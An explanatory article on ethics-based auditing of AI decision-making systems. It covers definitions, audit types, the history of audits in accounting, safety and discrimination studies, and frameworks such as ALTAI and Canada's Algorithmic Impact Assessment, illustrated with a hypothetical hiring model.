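# Ethics-based auditing of AI: its history, its many frameworks and tools, and why they are often used in isolation

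## What is an ethics-based audit of an AI system?

An ethics-based audit is a structured check of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, acts consistently with stated ethical principles. The auditor gathers evidence about what the system does and how people built and run it, then compares this evidence with principles such as fairness or respect for privacy. Much of the writing on such audits concerns software that makes or supports decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, what illness a patient has, or which job applicants get an interview. Accounting firms, start-ups, regulators, volunteer groups and academics have all worked on methods for these audits.

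*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing an entity's present or past behaviour for consistency with relevant principles or norms. The wording comes, with two changes, from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check. The earlier definition covered only organisations and listed regulations alongside principles and norms. Using "entity" instead allows the auditor to examine a piece of software or a single person as well as a firm. Removing regulations makes the audit a check on ethics rather than legality.

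Suppose a company receives more job applications than its staff can read. It uses a machine-learning model to score the applicants, and its recruiters interview those with the highest scores. The company has also published a principle of fairness, promising that its AI systems treat every applicant fairly. Its managers would like to tell applicants that the company keeps this promise, but nobody has written down what it means for the scoring model.

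### The parts of the definition

The subject of an audit, meaning whatever the auditor examines, can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system, according to Mökander and colleagues. It can also be a process, such as the way the hiring company tests each new version of its model. Mökander and colleagues define "system" broadly, borrowing a definition from the research organisation AlgorithmWatch that covers the decision-making model, the code, the input data and the whole environment of use. The recruiters who read the scores are therefore part of the system. The broad definition is useful because serious failures of automated systems come more often from what somebody asked the software to do than from mistakes in the code. If the company asked for a model that picks out people who resemble its past employees, the program may work perfectly and the problem may be the request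 itself.

The baseline is the standard against which the auditor judges the subject, and it has to exist before the audit begins. It can be the company's own published principles or a set from outside, such as the recommendation on AI of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, or the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI. Mökander and colleagues require only that the principles be coherent and justifiable. They accept that an audit is therefore not morally good in itself, since a company could pass one by faithfully following undemanding principles.

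*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) objects that auditing against principles gives the auditor little guidance on which definition of fairness to use. At the hiring company, fairness might mean that men and women reach the interview at the same rate, or that equally qualified men and women do, and a model can meet one definition while failing the other. In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021) had already conceded that the choice between incompatible definitions is political, but they argued that an audit can help people reach an imperfect but publicly defensible resolution. That answers part of the objection, but it also means that someone with the authority to choose must turn the principle into a testable criterion before the auditor can find anything. If the company makes that choice alone, it also decides how demanding the audit will be.

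*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation. The 2021 definition does not mention evidence, though the paper it comes from describes the use of evidence at length. Auditors can draw on outputs, training data, system logs, design documents and interviews with staff. According to Mökander and colleagues, the auditor must verify what the company claims about its system and procedures, and make sure that the records are sufficient to answer a later question from a public authority or a rejected applicant. The company's management remains responsible for the system's conduct.

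In this literature, independence is operational, meaning that the auditor works outside the ordinary chain of command. This reduces the risk of collusion and makes clear who is responsible for what when something goes wrong. A separate department of the same company could therefore audit the scoring model, but the data scientists who built it could not. Some proposals are stricter for particular systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, reserves its proposed audits for third parties with deep access to non-public information.

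A rival definition gives audits a different purpose. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its stated or implied objective. They therefore exclude studies of fairness in the abstract, and studies of toy models that researchers trained themselves, because nobody has to answer for the result. For Mökander and colleagues, an audit supplies information and prompts developers and managers to deliberate, but it does not tell them how to act. If the hiring company's auditor found a breach of the fairness principle and the managers took no action, the audit would still meet their 2021 definition. Under the definition by Birhane and colleagues, the auditor must at least have aimed at some consequence. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits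 of software that interprets DNA evidence, uses this second definition and argues that an audit does not end with a thorough analysis of performance.

### Why "ethics-based", and why beyond the law

Mökander and colleagues use "ethics-based" to indicate that ethics is the audit's baseline. They avoid "ethical auditing" because it could be misread as an audit conducted ethically, or as the ethical use of automated systems in auditing, for example by an accountancy firm.

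They also say that an ethics-based audit concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires. They describe it as a "soft yet formal" mechanism, soft because no law compels it and formal because the organisation officially states, documents and communicates it. They reason that an automated decision can deserve scrutiny even when it is legal. For example, the scoring model might mark down applicants who spent years caring for a relative. The law where the company operates may not protect this group, but the company would still have to reconcile the lower scores with its promise to treat every applicant fairly.

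Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, distinguishes ethics-based audits from technical audits, which check a system against specifications for accuracy or robustness, and legal audits, which check it against regulation. In his first example, a recruitment system kept rejecting a qualified woman because a data-collecting program had confused her with a namesake who had an alleged criminal offence on file. The failure was technical, since everyone involved, including the employer, would have benefited from a correct record. In his second example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI gathered billions of photographs from social media without the consent of the people in them. The public objected to the purpose and the method, so more accurate software would not have resolved the objection. Mökander acknowledges that the three types of audit overlap in practice, since auditors need technical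 tests to establish legal compliance, and few people would call a system ethical if it were unlawful or unreliable.

### The principles that supply the baseline

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six prominent sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and sorted them under five headings. Four come from medical ethics. Beneficence means promoting the well-being of people and the planet. Non-maleficence means avoiding harm, including invasions of privacy and misuse of the technology. Autonomy means that people choose which decisions to hand to machines and can take those decisions back. Justice means sharing benefits and avoiding unfair discrimination. Floridi and Cowls added explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. The hiring company's promise falls under justice,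 while a rejected applicant's wish to know the reason, and whom to complain to, falls under explicability.

Guidelines converge on these five principles somewhat less than Mökander and colleagues assumed. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a much larger body of guidelines and found convergence on a different five: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. Much of the difference is in the labels, because Floridi and Cowls include privacy in non-maleficence, and their principle of explicability covers transparency and much of responsibility. Beneficence and autonomy are harder to reconcile. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) reproduces the survey's tally, in which beneficence appeared in 49% of the 84 documents and the combined category of freedom and autonomy in 40%. Jobin and colleagues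 also found that documents that share a principle differ over what it means and how to put it into practice, and Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that their six sets of principles came from Western democracies or from initiatives of global scope. The five principles are useful as headings, but an auditor could not test a system against them as they stand.

### What separates an audit from its neighbours

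A code of ethics or of conduct is a statement of intent. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes codes of conduct as the more specific of the two, with concrete standards of behaviour that make violations easier to detect. Either can serve as a baseline for an audit, because an organisation that publishes a code accepts that outsiders may fairly judge it by those criteria. Publishing a code doesn't show that the organisation meets them, so the audit checks whether it does.

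A certificate is an official document in which a third party attests that something has reached a certain status or level. An audit can provide the grounds for a certificate but does not have to lead to one, and an organisation can audit itself purely for its own information.

An impact assessment studies the effects that a system has, or might have, on people. The Canadian government built its directive on automated decision-making around such assessments. An audit needs conduct to examine, a baseline and an independent auditor, but the hiring company's own project team could write an impact assessment before the model had scored any applicants and without first deciding what would count as acceptable. The distinction is not strict, though, because many audit procedures include an impact assessment.

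Smaller pieces of work are also called audits. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific claim and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation. An engineer at the hiring company who runs a bias test on the model is doing an evaluation. An auditor may use the result, but the test does not include an independent judgement of whether the model meets the company's principle.

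An auditing framework is a protocol that sets out what the auditor examines, who does the work, in what steps and against which baseline. An auditing tool is software or a document template that measures, explains, displays or records some property of a system. At the hiring company, the framework might require a review before each new version of the model is deployed, and a tool might chart the scores of different groups of applicants for that review. Mökander and colleagues complained that organisations often use these frameworks and tools in isolation.

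### Kinds of audit

In a technology-oriented audit, also called a narrow or algorithmic audit, the auditor tests the system itself, usually by feeding it many inputs and recording the outputs. At the hiring company, the auditor would run batches of applications through the model and compare the scores. In a process-oriented audit, also called a broad or governance audit, the auditor studies how the organisation designs, manages and oversees its systems. Here the auditor would examine how the company chose its training data, who approved the model, and what happens when a recruiter doubts a score. Mökander notes that outsiders can often carry out narrow audits without the company's permission, and that broad audits can uncover where a fault came from. He considers the two compatible and wants auditors to include the narrow tests in the broader procedure.

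In an internal audit, a separate unit of the same organisation examines the system; in an external audit, an outside body does, whether or not the organisation hired it. For example, the hiring company's own risk department might check the model against the fairness principle before recruiters start to use it. An outside firm or a university group might make the same check and give applicants a judgement from outside the company. According to Verma and colleagues, the public tends not to regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations seldom communicate the results. Verma and colleagues follow the more common usage, which counts a hired firm as external, but Birhane and colleagues call every auditor with a contract "internal", arguing that such auditors typically work to limit the company's liability and test its compliance.

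External audits can be collaborative or adversarial. In a collaborative audit, the hiring company would give the auditor access to its model, records and staff, and the auditor would test its claim of fairness. In an adversarial audit, outsiders would submit matched, fictitious applications without the company's cooperation and look for unequal treatment. Mökander describes the first as a way to provide assurance and the second as a way to expose harm, so readers of the findings have reason to ask which purpose the auditor had.

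Audits can also be classified by the kind of question the auditor asks about the system. *Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems* (Mittelstadt, 2016), which discusses how search engines and news feeds affect political debate, distinguishes three types. A functionality audit examines the rationale for decisions. The auditor of the hiring model would work out which features of an application raise or lower the score, and whether they are good reasons for rejecting someone. A code audit reviews the source code, so the auditor would check the scoring program for errors and for rules that, say, penalise an applicant's age. An impact audit examines the type, severity and prevalence of a system's effects. The auditor would look at who got interviews, who did not, and how much the difference matters.

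Each type of audit has limits. Mittelstadt notes that code written by large teams over many years can take more work to untangle than any auditor can manage, and that some bias emerges only when the program processes particular data, so a code audit would miss it. Functionality audits are difficult when no human can follow the model's reasoning. Impact audits need the least access, but they don't reveal causes. For example, shoppers who compare notes can discover that an online store charges them different prices, but not why. Mökander and colleagues therefore want auditors to combine all three.

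The names for types of audit are still unsettled. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) uses "functional" audit to mean a check on whether a system keeps performing as intended after its release. This is closer to a repeated performance test than to Mittelstadt's inquiry into reasons. The hiring model could pass that check every month by scoring applicants as its designers intended, even if nobody had asked whether its grounds for rejecting people were fair.

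## Where did the practice come from?

The names are unsettled partly because several professions were using the word "audit" before anyone applied it to AI. Accountants used it for a check on a company's books, safety engineers for a check on how an organisation manages its hazards, and social scientists for a kind of experiment that detects discrimination. Mökander traces AI auditing to these three traditions. AI auditors have borrowed methods from all of them, but the traditions had different aims, and those differences persist.

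### Financial auditing

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, because Roman officials examined accounts that people gave aloud. Auditors later turned to written records, and in the Middle Ages they checked the honesty of people in charge of money. The shareholders who owned large industrial companies did not run them, so they wanted a check on the managers who did. Mökander therefore dates modern auditing from 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act.

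According to *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a background paper for a British investigation of the audit market, companies with tradable shares had multiplied after 1825, and so had complaints of fraud. A parliamentary committee under William Gladstone concluded that regular, audited accounts would draw attention to the real state of a business. The Act required directors to draw up a "full and fair" balance sheet and give it to the auditors at least 28 days before the shareholders' meeting. The auditors could inspect the books at any reasonable time and ask the staff for help. Within 14 days they had to confirm the accounts or explain in their report why they would not, and every shareholder received a copy of the report before the meeting.

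These audits did not work well. Shareholders appointed at least one of the auditors, but the Act did not ensure that auditors were competent or independent. In 1856 Parliament replaced the Act and made audits optional, because ministers wanted companies to be as easy as possible to found. Parliament made audits compulsory again for most companies only in 1900, after scandals such as the collapse of the City of Glasgow Bank, which had hidden massive losses by falsifying its balance sheets. It waited until the late 1940s to reserve the work for people with recognised qualifications or special experience. Compulsory company audits date back to 1844, but they took about a century to acquire some of the features that now make financial audits credible.

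Judges, meanwhile, had to decide how suspicious an auditor should be. In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, auditors missed a fraud because they accepted a trusted manager's figures for the goods in stock. The court excused them. One judge compared an auditor to a watchdog rather than a bloodhound, meaning that auditors may presume honesty until something looks wrong, but must then investigate thoroughly.

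The accounting profession also lacked a common baseline for a long time, and in the early 1960s companies used widely different practices. Rolls Razor, a washing machine supplier, went into liquidation with liabilities of about £3.2 million, although its last accounts had shown net assets of about £1.6 million. In 1970 the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales set up a committee to write common standards. Financial auditors could then check a company's records against rules the company had not written, whereas AI auditors often have to use principles that the audited company chose.

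Until the 1980s, financial auditors mainly verified past transactions. In that decade they adopted risk-based auditing, in which they also examined how the organisation worked, to identify problems before they caused losses, and advised managers on improvements. Process-oriented audits of AI systems follow the same reasoning.

Advising a company makes it harder to judge it impartially. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, observed that auditors must be independent of the people they audit but do their best work when both sides cooperate. Many organisations respond to this tension with the three lines of defence, a model that gives managers, internal auditors and external auditors separate responsibilities for the same risks.

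In *The Audit Society*, Power (1997) also asked why auditing had spread so widely in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. By then there were audits of hospitals, teaching, technology and the environment, and he attributed the growth to political demands for accountability. He called auditing a ritual of verification. He argued that although auditors look for possible fraud, their primary function is to produce comfort. Shareholders who will never read a company's ledgers feel able to rely on its accounts because an auditor has followed a recognised procedure. Maltby disputes this thesis in *There is no such thing as audit society*, but grants that Power's terms are now widely used in the social sciences and serious journalism.

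Mökander draws a favourable lesson from Power. He argues that a regular and open audit procedure can help people with competing interests trust each other, even though no audit could remove every risk of an AI system. This is plausible only if the audit could have ended badly for the company. Applicants rejected by a scoring system, for example, would be better off staying suspicious than being reassured by a procedure that could never have detected unfair scoring.

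### Safety audits, software and business ethics

Safety auditing grew out of the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, where injuries and deaths were common and workers formed unions to demand better conditions. Safety auditors now inspect workplaces, food producers and airlines. Mökander quotes a definition in which a safety auditor checks whether a business follows both its own policies and the law. The check against the company's own policies closely resembles an ethics-based audit.

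Safety auditors contributed the practice of examining an organisation's culture as well as its machines. As with software, most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than broken components. A guard on a cutting machine may work perfectly while workers routinely remove it to meet a production target. An auditor who inspects only the machine will miss this, so safety auditors combine checklists with interviews. The same approach would help at the hiring company, because testing the model could not reveal that busy recruiters never open low-scoring applications.

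Safety audits can also fail. Food producers have had outbreaks of illness despite being audited. Staff can learn to complete the checklist without reducing the danger, and managers then feel safer than they should. Auditors also depend on the company for their evidence. Mökander expects AI auditors to have this problem too, because intellectual property rights and privacy law limit what they may see. He adds that institutions such as the British Safety Council and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration support safety auditors, but that AI auditors had no equally rigorous system of support in 2023.

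Computers added another difficulty, because programs are harder for auditors to read than ledgers. *Auditability of Software* (Weiss, 1980) surveyed techniques for making software auditable and their costs. The title implies that software can be auditable or not, and developers have to plan for auditability. If the hiring company overwrites its model every month and keeps no copies, auditors can't later reconstruct why an applicant received a low score in March.

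Business ethicists made ethics a subject for auditors. In *Ethics Management*, Kaptein (1998) proposed ways to audit the ethical content of an organisation, including whether the working environment encourages employees to behave responsibly. Such audits examine conduct even when it is legal. Ethics-based audits of AI extended this scrutiny to the software an organisation builds and uses.

### Audit studies of discrimination

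In the social sciences, an audit study is a field experiment in which researchers present people or organisations with applicants who are alike except for one characteristic, such as race, and record how each applicant fares. Mökander dates the method to the 1950s, but *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) credits economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who were looking for racial discrimination by landlords in the 1970s.

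Many of these researchers sent people, called testers, to ask about a flat or attend a job interview. But testers are expensive, and no two are identical. They also usually know what the study is about, so they may behave in ways that produce the expected result. In a correspondence test, researchers send letters or résumés instead and can control every word.

The best-known correspondence test is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They altered real résumés they had found online and sorted them into higher and lower quality. For most advertisements they sent two of each, randomly giving one résumé in each pair of similar quality a distinctively white name, such as Emily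 Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. They picked the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested.

Of the 4,870 résumés, those with white names received a callback 9.65% of the time, or about one in 10, and those with African-American names 6.45% of the time, or about one in 15. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of work experience did. Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

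A better résumé helped applicants with white names more than those with African-American names. With white names, the callback rate rose from 8.50% for lower-quality résumés to 10.79% for higher-quality ones. With African-American names, it rose from 6.19% to 6.70%, a difference small enough to be chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that employers who described themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" treated African-American names no more favourably than other employers did. This result is directly relevant to ethics-based auditing because these employers had published a principle that made no visible difference to their conduct, and reading their advertisements would not have revealed this.

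Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that the experiment had limits. They measured callbacks rather than job offers or pay, some employers may not have noticed the names, and newspaper advertisements are only one way to find work. The method also could show little about any single employer. For 83% of the advertisements, none of the fictitious applicants got a callback. Employers favoured the white names in about 8.4% of the advertisements and the African-American names in about 3.5%, so the evidence of discrimination comes from the overall pattern.

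Audit studies also break ordinary rules of research ethics. Researchers deceive people, waste their time and do not ask for consent, often hoping to show that some of them are breaking the law. Sandvig and colleagues explain that scholars have tolerated this because evidence of discrimination is so valuable to society. They contrast this tolerance with the reaction to a Columbia University professor who in 2001 sent restaurants a false complaint of food poisoning to study their customer service. His dean condemned the project, and two dozen restaurant owners sued.

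### Audits of algorithms from outside

Sandvig and colleagues proposed adapting the audit study to internet platforms. Their paper begins with SABRE, an airline reservation system that American Airlines developed with IBM and launched in 1960. Travel agents used it to book flights on many airlines and tended to choose the first flight on the screen. American's employees chose sorting rules that put the airline's own flights first, a practice they called "screen science". When Congress asked about this, the airline's president said that the preferential display was why it had built the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

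No comparable rule applied to search engines or social networks in 2014, so Sandvig and colleagues described five designs researchers could use to investigate them.

In a code audit, the researcher obtains the algorithm and examines it. Companies usually treat their algorithms as trade secrets, and publishing them could help spammers manipulate the results. A trusted group of experts could keep the code confidential, but Sandvig and colleagues doubted that even this would be enough. The discussion site Reddit had published most of its ranking code, yet expert programmers still disagreed publicly about what part of it did.

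In a noninvasive user audit, ordinary users answer questions about what a platform showed them or share their search results. The researcher does not interfere with the platform, so the legal risk is small. But users misremember, and they may not want to discuss their health or finances. Users are also not randomly assigned, so if poorer users report worse search results, the researcher cannot tell whether the algorithm responded to their income or to what they typed.

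In a scraping audit, the researcher writes a program that sends many requests to the platform and saves the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this technique to count the 76,897 narrow film genres in Netflix's recommendation system. Scraping suits information that is already public, but it too involves no random assignment. It may also breach a site's terms of service, and Sandvig and colleagues feared that such a breach was a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A federal court later ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the act.

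The sock puppet audit is closest to the work of Bertrand and Mullainathan. Computer programs pose as users who differ in one characteristic, and the researcher compares how the platform treats them. This lets the researcher control the experiment and study traits that real volunteers might hide, such as poverty or an HIV infection. But the programs feed false information into the platform, and the company could claim that this harms it. Too many false accounts might even change the behaviour under study.

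Sandvig and colleagues preferred a fifth design, the crowdsourced audit, in which paid people replace the programs. Researchers might pay people in many countries to run the same search and send in the results, which involves no deception. Sandvig and colleagues thought a real person using a website was unlikely to break the law, even when a program doing the same thing might. The main drawback is the cost, which volunteers could reduce. They called the volunteer version a "collaborative audit", though the volunteers collaborate with the researchers, and the company need not take part.

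Moving from landlords to platforms also changed the relationship between auditor and subject. The housing researchers were interested in how common discrimination was, not in any particular landlord. But auditing a search engine in practice meant auditing Google, which then had up to 98% of the market in some countries. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that algorithm audits are inherently oppositional and would provoke organised resistance from powerful companies. They wanted lawmakers to protect such research and imagined an "algorithm observatory" that would routinely audit platforms in the public interest.

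Journalists were doing similar work. Diakopoulos (2015), in *Algorithmic Accountability*, examined five cases in which reporters had used reverse engineering to work out how an algorithm behaved from its inputs and outputs. He treated algorithms as a form of power that the press should investigate like any other. Academic auditors later took a similar approach to commercial AI products. The best-known example, the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, found that systems for classifying faces by gender were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

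Sandvig and colleagues noticed a gap in their own proposal. Some discrimination is plainly illegal, but an auditor might also find behaviour that is merely questionable, and there was no equivalent of an accounting standard for judging it. They left open how society wants algorithms to behave.

### From principles to ethics-based audits

Many organisations published ethics principles for AI between 2016 and 2019. The Asilomar principles, which came out of a conference of AI researchers, and the Montreal Declaration both date from 2017. Google published its AI principles in 2018, and the European Commission's expert group and the OECD followed in 2019. Most of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues surveyed appeared in these years.

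Developers soon complained that the principles did not tell them what to do. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2020) argued that the debate had concentrated on the "what" of AI ethics and neglected the "how". An engineer at the hiring company who reads that AI should be fair still does not know which data to remove, which test to run or what result would be good enough. The paper therefore sorted the available tools by the principle each served and the stage of development at which someone could use it. In the same year, Raji and colleagues published a procedure for auditing a system inside the company that builds it.

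Ethics-based auditing got its name in two 2021 papers, one by Mökander and Floridi and the other by Mökander, Morley, Taddeo and Floridi. They proposed it as a way to close the gap between principles and practice. Mökander and colleagues base their case on the ideas that regular and transparent procedures make for good governance, that early attention to design prevents harm, and that an independent examiner is more objective. All three ideas have precedents in financial and safety auditing. The experimental tradition mainly contributed the technique of varying the input and comparing the output.

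People who test systems from outside and people who provide assurance from inside started with different aims. Mökander associates audit studies with activist research, in which scholars expose inequality to make the public react and bring about change. A professional firm works for a client that wants to reduce its risks and reassure others, so the firm produces the comfort that Power described.

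Suppose outsiders and an audit firm hired by a company both discover that the company's hiring model gives women lower scores. The outsiders can publish the gap at once, but they may not be able to explain it. The firm can search the training data and the company's records for the cause, and may get the model corrected before more applicants are rejected. But the company may decide whether applicants ever learn of the problem. The two kinds of audit are useful to different people, and a favourable report from the firm is weaker evidence when the firm has a commercial reason to please the company.

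### A market for audits

By the early 2020s companies could buy these audits. Mökander lists Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest accounting firms, among the providers of auditing or "assurance" services for AI. These firms had an advantage because they already had clients, staff and a reputation for checking things from financial auditing and accounting, an industry worth more than $110 billion. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, had produced a framework for auditing AI in 2018. Smaller specialists also entered the market, including BABL AI and ORCAA, the consultancy of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had criticised the misuse of algorithms in a 2016 book.

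Customers paid for audits to find faults before the public did, to prepare for regulation and to protect their reputations. Some also hoped that an audit would help them recruit staff. New York City gave employers a legal reason in 2021, when it enacted a law requiring bias audits of certain hiring software.

The market for AI audits grew faster than agreement about what an audit should involve. The sociologist Mona Sloane argued in 2021 that audits commissioned by technology companies are not independent enough. The same year, the researcher Jack Bandy pointed out that without common standards, outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim that its system has been audited. Mökander and colleagues warned that such claims might do more harm than good by giving a false sense of security. British shareholders had been in a similar position after 1844, when they received an auditor's report but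 had no assurance that the auditor was competent or independent.

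## Which auditing frameworks exist, and how do they differ?

Auditors who entered the market in the early 2020s already had many frameworks to choose from. Mökander and colleagues listed ten in their 2021 survey, all published between 2018 and 2020. They picked frameworks that were recent, relevant and from reputable organisations, and did not present the list as complete. Public bodies in Australia, Canada, Dubai, Singapore and the European Union wrote five, and the French and British data protection regulators wrote two. The other three came from the AI Ethics Impact Group, the Dutch organisation ECP and the World Economic Forum, whose framework dealt only with facial recognition.

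Most frameworks have been traced to one of two origins. Some began as national or regional AI strategies, such as those of Australia and Dubai, and these mostly set out ethical guidelines or dealt with legal questions. Others began with privacy regulators, who extended their existing methods to cover AI. Singapore's framework shares features of both groups, since the country's Personal Data Protection Commission wrote it to cover the governance of AI in general.

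The privacy regulators had years of experience in turning broad principles into procedures. The French regulator's privacy impact assessment, for example, requires an organisation to describe the context in which it uses personal data before judging whether the use is acceptable. British guidance added the rule that an organisation should independently evaluate software it buys from a supplier. The hiring company could not then excuse an unfair scoring model by blaming the supplier. But Mökander and colleagues warned that these frameworks tend to cover little besides privacy. A company that concentrates on one value may neglect others, for instance by deleting the data it would need to check for discrimination.

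Not all of the ten documents are full audit protocols. Several are sets of principles, which give an auditor a baseline but no procedure. Others are impact assessments, which provide questions but can leave the project team to answer them.

### The eight-step procedure

Despite this variety, Mökander and colleagues found that the frameworks converged on a procedure built around an impact assessment. They used a summary by the Information Accountability Foundation, which had divided the work into eight steps in 2019. At the hiring company, the steps might look like this:

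1. Describe the purpose of the system. The company writes down that the model ranks applicants so that recruiters can choose whom to interview.
2. Define the standards or verifiable criteria for the assessment. The company might decide that equally qualified men and women must reach the interview at the same rate.
3. Disclose the process, including the data and the parties involved. The company records where the training data came from and who built the model.
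4. Assess the impact on individuals, communities and the environment. Someone works out who loses interviews because of the model.
5. Evaluate whether the benefits and the reduced risks justify using the system. Managers weigh the saved time against the harm to wrongly rejected applicants.
6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent the system is. Engineers test whether small changes to a résumé produce large changes in the score.
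7. Document the results and the reasoning.
8. Reflect and evaluate periodically, so that later findings lead to changes.

The order is slightly odd, because managers must decide in step 5 whether the benefits justify the risks, which is hard to do before the model's reliability is assessed in step 6. In practice they would probably have to go back. More seriously, none of the eight steps is assigned to anyone independent, so the data scientists who built the model could complete all of them. The procedure meets the 2021 definition of an audit only if somebody outside the chain of command carries it out or checks the answers.

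Frameworks that share these steps can still differ a great deal in who answers the questions, what proof they need and what happens afterwards.

### The EU's assessment list

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to advise it on AI. In 2019 the experts published ethics guidelines and a draft list of questions for organisations to ask about their own systems. They then tested the draft through an online survey, interviews with European organisations and an internet forum. According to the Commission, more than 350 stakeholders took part. The experts presented the final list on 17 July 2020.

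*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, has seven baseline requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. It covers more than the privacy regulators' frameworks do. A team at the hiring company would have to consider whether disabled applicants can use the application form, how recruiters can overrule a score, and how much energy the model consumes.

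After the pilot, the experts shortened the draft list, removed overlapping questions and let users skip questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant. They also used fewer vague adjectives and separated legal obligations from recommendations. Both changes would help an auditor. For example, almost any company can answer yes when asked only whether it has taken "appropriate" measures.

ALTAI is a self-assessment completed by the organisation that develops, buys or uses the system. The experts encourage the organisation to involve other stakeholders, both internal and external. The evidence is the organisation's own account. The assessment produces an overview of which safeguards are in place and which are missing, rather than a pass or a fail. Organisations may also choose the elements they consider relevant and add others. This flexibility suits a list meant for everything from medical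 scanners to film recommendations, but it would let the hiring company leave out the most awkward questions about fairness and still say it had used ALTAI.

Mökander and colleagues suggested building ALTAI into an audit, in which an independent auditor could go through the company's answers and ask for the evidence behind each one. Since ALTAI's release, the EU has adopted binding rules for some AI systems in its AI Act. ALTAI does not replace those rules, but it was still available online as a voluntary list in June 2026.

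### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The Canadian government also relies on a questionnaire, but its departments must complete it, publish the results and meet requirements that depend on the score. According to *Progress on AI in government*, by the Government of Canada, the underlying directive on automated decision-making dates from March 2019. New systems have had to comply since April 2020, and the government has amended the directive three times, most recently in June 2025.

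The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It covers any system that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, even when an official makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of an AI tool that screens résumés and sends the best candidates to interviews. The hiring company's model would therefore be covered if a Canadian federal department used it, but the directive does not apply to private employers.

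The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Up to 55 of these are for the data the system uses and up to 52 for its effects, for example on people's rights, health and income. The rest are for the project (up to 22), the system (up to 17), the algorithm (up to 15) and the type of decision (up to 8). The mitigation questions are worth at most 77 points, 10 for consulting people and 67 for measures such as checking data quality or offering an appeal.

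The mitigation score matters only if it reaches 80% of its maximum. The tool then deducts 15% from the raw impact score:

- current score = raw impact score, if the mitigation score is below 80% of 77 points
- current score = 0.85 × raw impact score, if the mitigation score is 80% or more

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%.

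Suppose a department's résumé-screening model has a raw score of 49 points, or 29% of the maximum, which puts it in Level II. If the department has 62 mitigation points, a 15% deduction lowers the score to about 42 points, or just under 25%, and the model drops to Level I. With 61 mitigation points, there is no deduction and the model stays in Level II. One point for, say, a consultation can therefore change the department's obligations. This threshold can do only limited harm, because the deduction can lower a project by only one level, and a project with at least 90% of the risk points stays in Level IV whatever its safeguards.

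The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties that increase with a system's impact level. Level I systems need no outside review. At least one qualified expert must review a Level II or III system, and at least two must review a Level IV system. The department must publish the review or a summary. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The department's deputy head must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. The 2025 amendments strengthened the responsibilities of senior officials and the rules on testing, but duties still increase with impact.

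The weak point is the evidence, because the department that wants the system answers the questions. It should preferably do so with a team from several disciplines, and it must be ready to produce documents on request. Under the instructions, a team that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a team that knows little about its model may get a lower impact score than one that has investigated it thoroughly.

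#### A hiring tool under the Canadian assessment

In February 2024 the secretariat published the results of an assessment that closely resembles the hiring example. It covered a pilot of Knockri, a commercial system that conducts and scores job interviews automatically. Candidates record spoken answers, and the software looks for behaviour the employer considers relevant to the job. The secretariat wanted to use it for some administrative and executive posts, and estimated that interviewing 400 candidates in person would take more than 400 hours.

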